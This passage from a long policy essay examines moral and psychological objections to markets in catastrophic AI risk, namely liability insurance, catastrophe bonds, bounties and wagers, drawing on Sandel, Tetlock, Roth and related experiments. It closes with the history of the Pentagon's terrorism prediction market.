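The rule is also weaker if the law defines an interest loosely. In *The Moral Economy of Speculation*, the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) describes how American life insurers persuaded most states to let companies insure the lives of ordinary employees. When one Walmart assistant manager died, Walmart collected about $300,000 on his life and his family got none of it. Courts have also let people sell their policies to strangers, who then gain when the insured person dies. A rule for AI contracts would therefore have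 to restrict resale as well as the first purchase.

The sabotage objection is strong against large, anonymous wagers and heavily hedged bonds, but weak against ordinary bondholders, who would lose their money in a catastrophe. Liability insurance can make a developer careless, but it doesn't pay the developer to cause harm. Bounties carry a smaller risk of sabotage, in which an employee plants a flaw and has a friend claim the reward for finding it.

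### Gaining from other people's deaths

In 1765, eight hundred German refugees were without food or shelter on the outskirts of London. Speculators at Lloyd's, the insurance market, bet on how many would die within a week. Sandel points out that it is hard to say in economic terms what was wrong with these bets. The gamblers had not caused the refugees' plight, both sides of each bet had agreed to it, and the refugees presumably knew nothing about the betting. He thinks the bets were wrong because they expressed "dehumanizing attitudes." Indifference to suffering is a mark of bad character, he argues, and institutions that encourage it coarsen a whole society.

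Sandel also objects to giving investors a "rooting interest" in somebody's death. In the 1980s and 1990s, investors bought the life insurance policies of people with AIDS and collected the payout when they died. Someone who paid $50,000 for a $100,000 policy doubled the money if the patient died within a year, but earned half that annual return if the patient lived for two. The Humanist's *What Money Can't Buy* describes Warren Chisum, a Texas legislator who campaigned to eliminate programs for people with AIDS. In 1994 he told a newspaper that he had invested $200,000 in the policies of six AIDS patients and would make more money the sooner they died. A legislator who held "yes" contracts on an AI disaster while voting on AI safety laws would have a similar conflict of interest, because he would profit from a disaster that his vote could make more likely.

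Most bettors have no such power. In 2026, Senator Chris Murphy nevertheless criticised bets on war, saying that "people shouldn't be rooting for people to die because they placed a bet". In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) replies that betting on an event is different from hoping for it. People who bet on a bad hurricane season may simply expect one. He concedes that this defence works less well when death is a direct consequence of the event, as in a nuclear war.

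Boyd also thinks it seems wrong to bet that a disaster won't happen, even though the bettor wants everyone to live. He explains this with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should not use people merely as a means to our own ends. A bet in either direction treats human lives as a way to make money. Boyd acknowledges that a bet on a basketball game does too, so he narrows the complaint to the callousness of valuing lives only because one can profit from them.

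This version would condemn ordinary catastrophe bonds, because their investors are in effect betting that no disaster will happen. It might also condemn life insurers, which, as Roth notes, make money when their customers go on living. This is too broad, because wanting to profit doesn't show that someone values lives only for the profit. An insurer can care about its customers and still make a profit, and a bond investor supplies money that victims may badly need.

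Sandel's own examples suggest a narrower objection. In a lecture covered by The Daily Princetonian (2013), he distinguished investors in death from gravediggers, who also earn money from death but have no interest in any particular person dying. Buyers of AI disaster contracts would usually not know who the victims would be, which makes them more like gravediggers than investors in the life insurance policies of AIDS patients. But unlike gravediggers, they profit only if the deaths happen by a deadline. Sandel is undecided about bonds that bundle thousands of such policies. He says that betting against better public health seems less troubling than waiting for one sick man to die, but he questions whether it is.

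Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, philosophers at Georgetown University, reject the whole approach in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They argue that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. Anyone may publish a forecast of an AI disaster, and most people would be grateful for a good one, so on this principle selling the forecast cannot be wrong in itself. But the principle doesn't answer the sabotage objection. Brennan and Jaworski accept that the way people run a market can make it wrong, and a forecaster with $1 million at stake has a motive for sabotage that an unpaid one lacks.

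Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's exchange, weighs the distaste for such markets against the lives that better forecasts could save. If a market price gave officials enough warning to cut the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 3% to 2%, it would save ten lives a year on average. Someone who would still ban the market has to explain why the bettors' attitudes matter more than those lives. Sandel accepts this kind of comparison. He calls life insurance a compromise that societies made because it protects families, and he would judge the trade in AIDS patients' policies by weighing the cash it gave dying people against its effect on character.

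The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the forecasts would work. Richey argues that they would not, because a rising price would lead officials to prevent the attack, and everyone who had bet on it would lose. Traders who foresaw this would not buy, so officials would get no warning. A designer could reduce the problem by returning traders' stakes whenever the government intervened, though somebody would have to decide what counted as an intervention. The objection to gaining from death is too weak to justify a ban if the forecasts help, but it is strongest if they don't, because the bets then cause offence for little benefit.

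### Putting a price on a life

Some goods, such as friendship, can't be bought because paying for them destroys them. Sandel (2013) acknowledges that a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so anyone who objects to selling kidneys needs another reason. His reason is that buying and selling can change how people value a good. "Markets leave their mark", he writes in a passage quoted in Center for Genetics and Society's *What Money Can't Buy*, and market values sometimes crowd out other values worth keeping. Rory Smead, a philosopher whom Northeastern University interviewed about prediction markets, says the same of betting, "When we bet on things, we change our attitudes toward them". Supporting this psychological claim requires evidence of people's attitudes before and after they bet.

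Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people properly value things in different ways. They use a hammer, admire a painting, love a child and respect a stranger. Market norms suit things that people merely use, because buyers need to consider only their own wants and can leave without giving a reason if they dislike the terms. But citizens share their safety from disasters, and Anderson holds that they should decide how much protection to have by arguing with one another, and that the amount each would pay cannot settle the question.

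A developer deciding whether to take a precaution puts an implicit value on human life, even if nobody writes down a figure. Suppose a $5 million precaution would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by one in a thousand, saving ten lives on average. A developer that decides against it has treated those lives as worth less than $500,000 each. Putting a price on an AI disaster might seem to be exactly what Anderson opposes, since it can require a figure for each human life, as Weil's formula for punitive damages does. But an explicit figure at least lets the public see the choice and object to it.

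Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford, makes a different reply to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*. She argues that people can buy or sell something without thinking its price expresses its worth. A religious person can buy a Bible, and a paid caregiver can love the children in her care. Even when a sale reflects a poor way of valuing something, Satz sees no reason in that to ban it: "In a liberal society, we give people the right to be crude."

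Brennan and Jaworski add that the meaning of a market is a convention that people can change. Their example is the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who used to show respect for dead relatives by eating them. The practice spread kuru, a fatal brain disease, which gave the Fore good reason to find another way to show it. By the same argument, if a market in disasters would save lives but people take it as an insult to the victims, they should change how they interpret it.

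A society would do well to change the convention that betting on mass death is contemptuous, but an individual official or company cannot change it alone. While most people still see such bets that way, anyone who opens an exchange for them knows that victims' families will take it as contempt. The argument from convention therefore shows that such a market need not always be wrong, but not that it would be acceptable today.

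The objection that remains after these replies is mostly Anderson's point about who should decide. It applies to all four mechanisms when private parties decide how much safety the public gets. An insurer that chooses which precautions to require is making a public decision based on its own expected losses. A legislature can address this by setting minimum precautions and letting insurers require more. The objection is not a reason to have no price at all.

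### When a price becomes a permission

The best-known evidence that a price can encourage the conduct it penalises comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents arrived after closing time over 20 weeks in 1998. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay behind with their child. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late, and they dropped it at the start of the seventeenth. The other four charged no fine.

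| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, the first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, the whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

These figures are averages per centre. Lateness roughly doubled under the fine, and it stayed high when the fine ended.

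Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The fine may have taught parents that the penalty for lateness was mild. Earlier, they might have feared that the centre would expel a child whose parent was late too often, but now 10 shekels seemed to be the worst that could happen. Alternatively, parents who had been reluctant to take advantage of a generous teacher may have begun to see themselves as buying extra childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini use the phrase "once a commodity, always a commodity" to explain why, on this account, parents went on treating the extra childcare as a service after it became free.

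Sandel made a similar argument about pollution in 1997, when the US government wanted to let countries trade permits to emit greenhouse gases. He argued that a fee, unlike a fine, doesn't express disapproval, so letting companies pay to pollute makes pollution "just another cost of doing business". He has since softened this view because, unlike littering, emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself. But he still objects to rich countries paying others to reduce emissions on their behalf, since this undermines a sense of shared sacrifice. Training an AI model isn't wrong in itself either, but skipping a precaution that could prevent thousands of deaths is closer to littering, so Sandel's original argument is stronger in that case.

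Hajin Kim (2023), in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, tested Sandel's claim on more than 2,300 Americans. They read about an invented pollutant, malzene, and were randomly told that the government had done nothing about it, limited emissions, taxed them, or created tradable permits. The tax did not make malzene pollution seem less wrong than the limit did, and the permits made it seem at most about 2 points less wrong on a 100-point scale. When a company polluted within the rules, 44% of those who had read about the limit thought it was behaving badly, compared with 58% for the tax and 65% for the permits.

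Kim also points out that any rule short of a complete ban permits some pollution, and that a limit permits it for free. Critics who contrast a price with a ban are therefore comparing a lenient rule with a strict one. Likewise, compulsory insurance would at least make AI developers pay for any risks they are now allowed to take for free.

Her experiment measured what the public thinks after reading one short description, but Sandel's argument is also about the people who pay. The evidence from childcare on how payers respond is mixed. In an online survey describing the day-care situation, respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine. Real parents in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine were also late less often under a penalty. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups there fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in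 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. The penalty applied at all the town's centres, so there was no comparison group, but a fall of that size is hard to reconcile with a general rule that fines encourage lateness.

The French penalty differed from the Israeli one in ways that matter for AI. The town consulted parents first and explained how lateness affected the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The danger therefore seems to come from a charge that is small and fixed, and that appears to be the worst consequence of being late.

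A liability cap can have all three features. If lawmakers cap what a developer owes at $50 billion, they announce in advance that the developer will face nothing worse, however large the disaster. After a $1 trillion disaster, the developer and its insurer would pay for at most 5% of the damage. Bankruptcy also limits a developer's losses, but a limit written into law is easier to mistake for public approval. Trout's proposed fee for each training run is even more like permission, since the developer pays it and then goes ahead with the run.

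Compulsory insurance is less exposed than it first appears to the objection that payment can seem to buy permission, because an insurer can refuse cover, much as a day-care centre can exclude a child. The objection does apply if insurers compete so fiercely that they never refuse anyone. It also applies to the proposed surcharge on catastrophe bonds, which would be small beside a leading lab's spending on safety, just as the fine in Haifa was less than 1% of the monthly day-care fee. Fines backed by bounties could become prices too, unless repeat offenders also lost the right to operate. The objection doesn't apply to wagers, because developers pay nothing and so cannot think they have bought anything.

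Charging for permission to cause harm works when money can compensate for the harm. If late parents had paid the teachers enough, for example, everyone could have been better off. But no payment can justify risking a disaster that would kill the people who should receive the money, or one so large that nobody could pay for it. A legislature therefore needs to forbid some conduct, whatever the developer offers to pay.

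### People who never agreed to the risk

Developers, insurers and investors would all agree to their contracts, but the people an AI disaster might kill would not be asked. Satz's *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) helps explain why this might matter. She looks for four features that make a market harmful: weak agency, vulnerability, extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society. Agency is weak when people know too little to judge a deal, or when others make the decision for them. People are vulnerable when they need something so badly that they will accept almost any terms.

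The public's agency in a market for AI risk would be weak in both respects. Most people cannot judge how dangerous a new model is, and the developer and insurer would settle the terms between themselves. The contract would also concern extreme harm, since it covers catastrophes. Vulnerability would matter more after a disaster, when a family that had lost its home might quickly accept a small payment because it could not afford to wait for a court.

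The obvious reply is that the AI system creates the danger, and without the contract these people would face the same danger with less chance of compensation. Pedestrians never consent to the risk from traffic either, but compulsory car insurance exists largely to protect people whom drivers injure. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one of eight billion people veto a new technology, including one that would save millions of lives. Democratic governments instead let voters or their representatives decide which risks are acceptable.

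Foreigners have no vote in a national legislature, however, and an AI disaster could cross borders. Suppose the US Congress capped a developer's liability at $200 billion and barred lawsuits against anyone else. If a disaster caused $1 trillion of damage and the victims shared the money in proportion to their losses, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar. A victim in Kenya would have had no say in the cap. If other countries' courts respected it, that person would lose part of their claim for the benefit of an American company.

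The consent objection is therefore strongest against liability caps, which limit the rights of people outside the deal. It has some force against bonds that pay the developer and leave victims to sue for their share. It has little force against uncapped insurance that pays victims directly, and bounties that prevent a disaster benefit the people who never agreed. Wagers usually give victims nothing, but they don't take away any claim victims had. For human extinction, the question is whether anyone has the authority to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

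### Faults that a designer can repair

Better market design can answer much of the objections about sabotage, permission and consent, for example by letting insurers refuse cover or by protecting foreign victims' claims. Those changes would not answer the objections to profiting from death and to pricing a life, so these are closer to repugnance in Roth's sense. The arguments for banning a market on those grounds are weaker, especially when the market would save lives.

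For wagers, though, rules that guard against sabotage undermine the defence that forecasts save lives. Suppose an exchange limits each trader to $100, and a trader discovers that the chance of a disaster is really 4% when a contract paying $1 costs 2 cents. The trader can buy 5,000 contracts and expect a profit of $100. Few people would spend weeks investigating AI systems for that. A higher limit would attract better research and so make the forecasts more likely to save lives, but it would also let anyone willing to cause the disaster earn more from it. Insurance doesn't face this conflict, because insurers have a financial reason to study the risk but keep more of their money when no disaster happens.

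## What sets off public disgust, and whether it is the real obstacle

Opponents can close a market even when the moral case for it is sound, so its designers need to know what provokes opposition. Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether the cause is the type of deal, the way its sponsors describe it, or a sudden burst of publicity. Disgust may also matter much less than people think, and most markets in disaster might fail even without it.

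### Four explanations

Roth treats repugnance as a reaction to kinds of transaction. He lists markets that people find repugnant or once did, and groups life insurance, gambling and prediction markets under "risk". On this account, a sponsor can't persuade the public to accept a repugnant market, but can sometimes build a different kind of market, as Roth did with kidney swaps. Opposition to wagers on mass death should therefore be stable and depend little on the stakes or on how many lives the forecasts would save.

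It is hard to know in advance which kind a new market belongs to. The law treats a supplier's payment to a company's purchasing agent as a criminal kickback, yet hardly anyone minds when airlines give free miles to business travellers who choose flights their employers pay for. An AI catastrophe bond could look like insurance to one person and gambling to another. If we classify the bond only after seeing how people react, Roth's account would fit any reaction, so it could not help us predict one.

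The psychologist Philip Tetlock traces the disgust to comparing money with something sacred, such as life, honour or justice. People refuse to weigh sacred values against ordinary goods, and he calls a choice that forces them to do so a taboo trade-off. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people respond to such choices with outrage but often go along with them when they are described as routine, or as tragic, meaning that something sacred is at stake on both sides. If he is right, a compulsory insurance law could pass easily when a minister presents it as a way to look after victims, but cause fury if she justifies it by pricing each life at $10 million.

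Publicity may matter more than the type of deal or how it is described. People can't object to a market they have never heard of, so a contract might trade for years without complaint and then come under attack within a day of a disaster or an advertisement. *Explaining Reluctance to Benefit from Others' Misfortune* (Lelieveld, Inbar and Van Dijk, 2018) describes websites that let people bet on how many large hurricanes would hit the United States until public outrage forced them to stop. This explanation is more an inference from such cases than a developed theory like Roth's or Tetlock's. If it is right, backlashes will follow news, and one market can provoke a backlash while another with the same design does not, because only the first received prominent coverage.

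Insurance specialists often explain missing markets without mentioning disgust, as Evans did with the shortage of new cyber catastrophe bonds. If these explanations are usually right, markets in disaster will mostly fail slowly, because nobody can price the losses, buyers won't pay, or the payout trigger is poor. In that case, mechanisms that offend nobody will fail about as often as those that offend many.

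Several of these explanations could be partly true. Publicity could determine when people notice a market, while the type of deal or its description could determine what they think of it. The commercial explanation is harder to combine with the others, because it implies that answering every moral objection would not help most of these markets.

### Wanting the disaster to happen

The experiments closest to catastrophe finance concern people who gain from a disaster they could not have caused. Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012), in *Benefiting From Misfortune*, asked 97 people online about a fictional fund manager who bought "catastrophe bonds". Some read that the bonds became valuable because an earthquake devastated a poor country, and others that they did so because no earthquake happened. Participants blamed him more when he gained from the earthquake (an average of 4.33 on a nine-point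 scale) than when he gained because there wasn't one (2.35).

Real catastrophe bonds reward investors when no disaster happens, so the lower figure better indicates how people would judge an ordinary bond investor. Mr. Green's earthquake bonds were closer to the "yes" contracts on an exchange, which pay if the event happens. But the participants had no reason to doubt the description they were given, and a hostile headline could mislead newspaper readers in the same way.

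In another experiment, with 116 people and a hurricane in place of the earthquake, Inbar and colleagues tested whether people blamed Mr. Green because of what he seemed to want. Half the participants read that he bought the bonds only to offset losses elsewhere in his firm, so the firm would earn the same whether or not the hurricane struck.

| What Mr. Green bought | How much he seemed to want a hurricane (1–9) | Blame (1–9) |
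|---|---|---|
| Bonds that pay if a hurricane strikes | 7.35 | 4.78 |
| The same bonds, to offset the firm's losses | 2.72 | 2.26 |
| Bonds that pay if no hurricane strikes | 1.20 | 2.76 |
| The same bonds, to offset the firm's losses | 2.92 | 2.45 |

Blame rose only when people thought he was hoping for the hurricane. It fell by about half when the bonds offset a loss, even though they still paid out on a disaster. The insurable-interest rule makes nearly the same distinction. On this evidence, a power company that bought "yes" contracts to cover the failure of its grid would attract little blame, but people would put more on a bond investor who had shorted enough AI shares to profit from a disaster.

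The outcome of a bet seems not to matter. When 200 people read about an investor who bet that a company's shares would fall, they blamed him more than an investor who bet on a rise (3.68 against 2.55), whether the shares then rose or fell. A market in AI disasters could therefore cause offence before any disaster had happened.

Inbar and colleagues argue that Tetlock's theory can't explain these results, because a person who bets against a hurricane mixes money with human life just as much as one who bets on it. His theory may still hold for other deals. A developer that pays a fee before a risky training run doesn't want a disaster, so any anger at the fee would have to come from the trade-off between money and lives.

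The disgust in these experiments was also fairly mild. Even the harshest average rating, 4.78, was just below the middle of the scale. The typical participant thought the bet somewhat wrong, and Inbar and colleagues did not ask whether anyone wanted to ban it.

Distaste can also keep customers away. Lelieveld and colleagues gave 104 students in Toronto $3 each and let them bet on whether another player would draw a winning marble. When the odds slightly favoured the player, 79% of the students bet on a win. When the odds were slightly against the player, only 31% bet on a loss, and 57% still bet on a win. Betting the full $3 on a win in that case cost them about 29 cents on average.

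Audience members behaved similarly on a Dutch game show, where they won a bonus for guessing which prize was in a suitcase. A large prize in the suitcase was bad news for a contestant who was still playing, because the contestant could no longer win it. While contestants were still playing, the guesses averaged about €60,000 below the mean of the remaining prizes. Once contestants had settled for a fixed sum and could no longer lose, the guesses averaged about €315,000 above it. Every guess was equally likely to be right, so nobody gained by guessing low. Lelieveld and colleagues suggest that people avoid betting on a misfortune partly because they feel, wrongly, that doing so makes it more likely.

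These results make disgust harder to distinguish from commercial failure. If people found it distasteful to bet on "yes", an exchange could close for lack of buyers without anyone having denounced it. Until then, its prices would understate the danger. However, acting on a scruple is easy when it costs only 29 cents. A hedge fund with millions at stake would probably have fewer scruples, and a company buying insurance has no reason for them, because it isn't hoping for the loss.

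### Money on one side, a life on the other

Tetlock's evidence comes mostly from deals that look nothing like insurance. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of 127 students recruited from campus political groups in the early 1990s. The students were asked about five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine contested ones, including organs, votes and adoption rights. The contested purchases scored 4.48 on a seven-point index of outrage, compared with 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians hardly objected to any of the purchases, though the study had only 12 libertarians, and socialists disliked even the ordinary purchases more than the other groups did. So whether people consider a deal taboo can depend on their community.

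Merely raising the subject increased opposition. Tetlock and colleagues asked the students whether they would volunteer for a campaign against the sale of adoption rights, half of them before they saw the list of deals and half after. Among mainstream liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 out of 7 for those asked before and about 5.6 for those asked after. A government that consulted the public on a market in AI disasters might create some of the opposition it was trying to measure.

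In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital administrator making a decision. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Participants also read that he had decided either quickly or after much thought.

| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
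|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for deliberating when he had to choose between two lives, but worse of him when the choice was between a life and money. Even when he saved Johnny, their outrage was 3.43 if he had hesitated over the money and 1.51 if he had not.

A regulator of AI risk would have a problem if people judged it in the same way, because it cannot decide whether a $5 million precaution is worth requiring without the kind of deliberation that made Robert look bad. It might do better to compare the lives the precaution would save with the lives $5 million would save elsewhere, such as in pandemic preparedness, since people seem to respect slow decisions when lives are weighed against other lives.

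However, the two versions of Robert's dilemma describe different situations, so the experiment shows that people tolerate some trade-offs better than others. It doesn't test whether people will accept the same trade-off when it is described differently. Tetlock later found that they often do, but a sponsor in a public dispute does not control the description. Opponents can call a scheme a price list for the dead even if the minister proposing it calls it victim protection.

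Some people still oppose a market after its designer has fixed every fault they name. Economist Bryan Caplan's *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises a study by Tetlock in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoptions. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be alternatives to a market. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every alternative had failed. About 60% of respondents were still opposed. So about a third of the opponents had given reasons that a designer could address, while the rest either had reasons they hadn't stated or objected to the trade itself.

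Caplan also describes students' reactions to politicians who explained their positions on abortion. The more complex the trade-off a politician described, the less students on his own side trusted him, and he gained little from the other side. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win support for pricing AI risk by patiently explaining it.

Adding money can also make people less willing to accept a deal. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes an experiment on a proposed agreement over Iran's nuclear program. Participants who regarded the program as sacred were angrier and less supportive when the United States also offered Iran $40 billion. Similarly, people might be insulted by an offer to pay them in advance for bearing a risk, even if they would gladly accept the same sum as compensation afterwards.

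Nobody can protect every sacred value without limit. In *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017), Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argue that studies of these values have mostly used low stakes, and that deference to them must decline as the stakes rise. Governments then put a hidden price on lives, and politicians blame one another for it. On this argument, a market in AI risk is vulnerable because it publishes a price that officials normally keep hidden.

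### How far benefits change minds

If repugnance is a fixed constraint, telling people about the benefits of a market should make little difference to their views. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, tested this on 2,666 Americans, each of whom chose between the present ban on paying kidney donors and one of eight systems that would pay them. The systems differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash, or something like a tax credit) and the payer (the patient or a public agency). Respondents then chose again for each of five assumed increases in the number of transplants.

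Average support for paying donors was 57% if it produced no extra transplants and about 70% if it met the entire demand. Support was about 15 points lower when patients paid than when a public agency did, a slightly larger difference. Respondents thought it unfair for patients to pay. The amount and form of the payment had no effect.

Roth's account fits the finding that the amount paid matters little, because people who object to a kind of transaction shouldn't care much about its price. It fits less well with the finding that the payer matters, because a donor who receives $30,000 for a kidney has sold it whether the money comes from an agency or the patient. Roth could reply that these are different kinds of transaction, but his account predicts less with each such distinction he adds.

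The averages also conceal a sharp split. About 46% of respondents supported payment at every level of transplants, 21% opposed it at every level, and 18% switched from opposing it to supporting it as the number rose. Elias and colleagues describe the choice with a simple formula:

U = Π + γQ

A person supports the new system if U = Π + γQ is at least zero. U is how much better or worse they think the new system is than the present one, Π is how much they like or dislike the new system's rules, Q is the increase in transplants, and γ is how much they value each unit of that increase. Suppose someone's Π is −30 and their γ is 0.5 for each percentage point of the shortage that the system removes. They would switch at 60 points, because −30 + 0.5 × 60 = 0. With a Π of −80, they would need 160 points, so they would oppose the system even if it removed the whole shortage, which is 100 points.

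A person with a large but finite objection would therefore give the same answers as one who holds the human body sacred. Some of the 21% might change their minds when the question is AI risk, because preventing a disaster that would kill millions is a far larger benefit than ending the kidney shortage. But Elias and colleagues could tell respondents how many transplants to assume. Nobody can tell voters with any confidence how many AI disasters an insurance law would prevent, so fewer of them will be persuaded by that benefit.

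Respondents who always opposed payment were also less likely to support it when money was at stake. Elias and colleagues let respondents decide whether the researchers would give money to a foundation that favours compensating donors, a choice that could affect the respondents' own earnings. Of those who always opposed payment, 21.4% agreed, compared with 42.9% of everyone else.

Only half the survey's respondents had to judge the systems on exploitation, human dignity, fairness and similar principles. Support was similar in both groups, so prompting people to think about the ethics of a market did not turn them against it. This counts against the simplest version of the publicity explanation. But Elias and colleagues allow that an emotional appeal might have had an effect, and a photograph of a disaster next to a trader's profits is much closer to that than a questionnaire is.

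A market designer's options also depend on what people object to. *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?* (Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig, 2021) reports two studies in which 1,554 people judged market transactions. In a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers recommend protecting poor people when the public mainly fears that a market will exploit them, and reducing the risk and explaining it clearly when the public mainly fears an unknown risk. The risk from AI would be hard to explain clearly because experts disagree about its size.

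### Repugnant but legal, acceptable but banned

Public disgust does not decide which markets can exist, since the most repugnant ones are often legal. British respondents in research by Leuker and colleagues found carbon trading and the sale of permits to shoot rare animals highly repugnant, yet both are legal in Britain. This may be because few people ever see a carbon trade, or because governments wanted the market and were willing to put up with the distaste.

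Roth and Wang found that Germany and Spain ban some markets against the wishes of most people there. Kidney exchange between rich and poor countries suggests why. Roth and Wang report that members of the transplant profession in Spain and elsewhere opposed it, and secured European rules against it by likening it to organ trafficking. A small, well-placed group can therefore stop a market that most of the public would accept, and a few legislators or a professional body could do the same to a market in AI risk. But Roth and Wang polled only about 500 people in each country, and they warn that their surveys might not predict a referendum.

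Public feeling matters more once a ban exists, because it helps determine whether the ban works. In an interview for The New Bazaar, Roth asks why it is so easy to buy drugs and so hard to hire a hitman, when American law punishes both trades severely. His work with Wang suggests that bans need public support, and contract killing has hardly any defenders. A ban on bets on AI disasters would probably have less support than a ban on contract killing, and traders could also get around it by betting in ordinary markets.

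In the same interview, he mentions that prosecutors have charged people with using inside information to bet on whether Venezuela's president would stay in office. The charges concern cheating, so they are weak evidence of whether the public minds betting on war and regime change when everybody has the same information.

People may also become more tolerant of a market when they need it. Erkut and Kübler, in *Repugnant Transactions*, raise this question about Jens Spahn, a former German health minister who publicly opposed commercial surrogacy and then became a parent through surrogacy abroad. If need does soften people's judgments, insurance has an advantage over wagers that is unrelated to its moral merits, because many firms want cover but few people need to bet.

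The gap between what people find repugnant and what the law bans weakens the claim that disgust is decisive. But it doesn't show that commercial problems stop markets in disaster instead, because carbon trading and surrogacy have plenty of customers. Testing the commercial explanation requires markets with recorded sales, prices and closing dates.

### From kidneys to catastrophes

Much of this research concerns organs, sex and surrogacy, where a poor person may be selling something to a richer one. That is why the income gap between the parties had such a large effect in Hild and Schmidhäuser's experiment. An AI developer and its insurer are both rich, so the fear of exploiting the seller should matter much less. The danger to people outside the deal should matter more, since it has no equivalent in a kidney sale. The results about payment are therefore a weak guide to what people would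 think of AI insurance. The effect of changing who pays may apply better to AI insurance, because it came from a concern about fairness. A public pool that compensated all victims might meet less resistance than a private scheme that covered only those who could pay.

The experiments on gaining from disaster apply best to AI risk markets because they describe financial bets, but they probably understate how badly people would react to a wager on AI. Inbar and colleagues chose an earthquake because nobody could suspect Mr. Green of causing it. People could suspect someone who bet on an AI disaster of helping to cause it, especially if the bettor worked for an AI developer.

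All these experiments also show people a deal they would normally never see. Few voters read reinsurance contracts, so average opinion is a poor guide to whether a backlash will start, but a better guide to how people will react once a scandal has drawn their attention. Even then, a backlash doesn't need a majority. The 21% of Americans who opposed paying kidney donors whatever the benefit would be more than enough to pressure senators with complaints.

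On present evidence, the best guide to whether people will find a market in disaster offensive is whether somebody in it would welcome the disaster. That is a narrower version of Roth's account, and it puts wagers at much greater risk than insurance or ordinary bonds. But the experiments can't show whether such offence is what actually ends these markets. For AI risk, the four explanations give different forecasts:

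| What decides the outcome | Insurance | Catastrophe bond | Bounty | Wager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of transaction | Accepted, as other insurance is | Accepted if people see it as insurance, opposed if they see it as a bet | Accepted, as a reward for preventing harm | Opposed, whatever the stakes or benefits |
| Money set openly against lives | Opposed if officials weigh premiums against deaths, accepted as help for victims | Opposed if the payout depends on a count of deaths | Accepted, unless the fine looks like a fee for breaking the rules | Opposed, but less so if sponsors present it as a warning system |
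| Publicity | Ignored until a disaster leads to disputed claims | Ignored until a disaster draws attention to investors' returns | Ignored unless a very large reward makes the news | Attacked soonest, because it has to advertise for traders |
| Price, demand and design | Scarce without a legal mandate or government backstop | Small, because investors want high returns for a risk they can't judge | Works for as long as somebody funds it | Fades through thin trading, with or without critics |

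## The terrorism futures market and terrorism insurance

Governments have tried versions of all four mechanisms (wagers, insurance, catastrophe bonds and bounties) against terrorism. Because the danger is much the same in each case, it is easier to see whether the public objects to the mechanism itself.

### A small experiment in forecasting

The Policy Analysis Market began as a small research grant. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Michael Foster, who ran quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA in 2000 to pay for work on prediction markets. DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001, four months before the 11 September attacks, and by December it had chosen two small firms. One was Net Exchange, founded by Caltech professor John Ledyard, which hired Hanson and his colleague David Porter as subcontractors. Each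 firm would get $100,000 for six months. DARPA planned to give one of them another $750,000 over two years, but later found enough money to continue with both.

The team wanted to forecast instability around the world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, which was to judge the outcomes in each country, charged so much that the team settled for eight countries: Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. Other contracts would cover the American economy, world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. The team planned about a hundred basic markets in total.

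Traders could also bet on combinations of events. *Betting On Terror* (Bailey, 2003) gives the example of a coup in Saudi Arabia. If traders put the chance at 10% with American troops in the country and 5% without them, the difference could help officials decide whether to withdraw the troops. It could also mislead them. If traders expected the troops to leave only once the country was calm, a coup would look less likely after a withdrawal even if the withdrawal did nothing to prevent it.

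Combinations are hard to trade because there are so many of them. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible combinations of answers, and few would attract both a buyer and a seller. In the first trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tried an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. In laboratory tests, six traders using such mechanisms set 255 independent prices in five minutes, and the market maker was the most accurate method.

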